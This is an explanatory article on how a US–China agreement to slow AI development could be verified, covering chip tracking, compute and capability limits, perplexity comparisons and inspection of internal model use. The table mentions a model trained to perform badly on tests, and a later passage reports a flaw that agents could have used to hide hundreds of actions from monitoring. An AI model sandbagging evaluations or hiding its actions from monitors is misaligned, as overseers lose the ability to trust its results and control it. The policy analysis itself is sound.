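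The chip controls have mixed effects on the chances of a deal. They lengthen the American lead, which makes it safer for the United States to slow down first. But an agreement that froze the present gap would keep China behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never agree to stay behind permanently, and that the United States should use the threat of restricting trade to win a deal that binds both sides. That threat works only if Beijing believes Washington would lift the restrictions in return for an agreement, because otherwise China gains little by agreeing.

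### What an agreement would have to verify

Competitors will keep to a limit only if they can tell when someone breaks it. What inspectors need to see depends on the kind of limit.

| Limit | What inspectors have to check | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | How many chips a developer has and what they are doing | Hidden or rented chips, better algorithms |
| Capability | Test results for every strong model, including unreleased ones | An undisclosed model, or one trained to do badly on the tests |
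| A wait before new models help with research | Records of how staff and AI agents use each model | Use that the records do not capture |
| A wait before release | Whether customers have access | Unlimited use inside the company |

Computing power is the easiest to check from outside, because the largest data centres are visible from space. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track the location of chips, which makes them harder to hide. But a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to recognise, because the model spends much of the time writing answers, just as it does when serving customers.

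Algorithms could also keep improving under a limit on training compute. If compute stopped growing and efficiency still tripled each year, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of 15-fold, and the ECI record would rise by about 5.7 points a year instead of 14. Inspectors would have to lower the compute limit regularly to hold progress at a chosen pace.

Amodei prefers limits based on capability, under which a company could not train or use a model above a certain level without suitable safeguards. OpenAI similarly proposes capping how far AI may surpass humans, and raising the cap as safety methods improve. It suggests measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

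OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that developers calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. For example, they may split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total error of 2,400 units. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average error per token. If one model splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their scores are 11.0 and 7.4, which wrongly makes the second look better. Perplexity may also miss gains from reinforcement learning, which improves how a model solves problems more than how it predicts ordinary text.

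A rule about internal use requires the most access to check. The evaluators now working at Anthropic could check such a rule if they could see complete records. But an earlier review at OpenAI found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its safeguards on released products, but the reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, had not verified the fixes. The companies also choose their own evaluators, and a binding agreement would need to change that.

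Speed of detection matters as much as access. Suppose everyone agrees to improve by no more than 7 ECI points a year, and one developer secretly continues at 14. If inspectors catch it after one month, it has gained only about 0.6 points on the others. After six months, it has gained 3.5 points, equal to three months of work at full speed. Frequent inspections would therefore make cheating much less attractive if a penalty followed. OpenAI's proposal does not specify the penalty or who would impose it.

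The United States and China seem very unlikely to give each other's inspectors the kind of access employees have. They could instead start with an agreement to count chips and limit the largest training runs, which would expose fewer secrets. The agreement would have to allow a wide margin for error, because the high end of Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times the low end.
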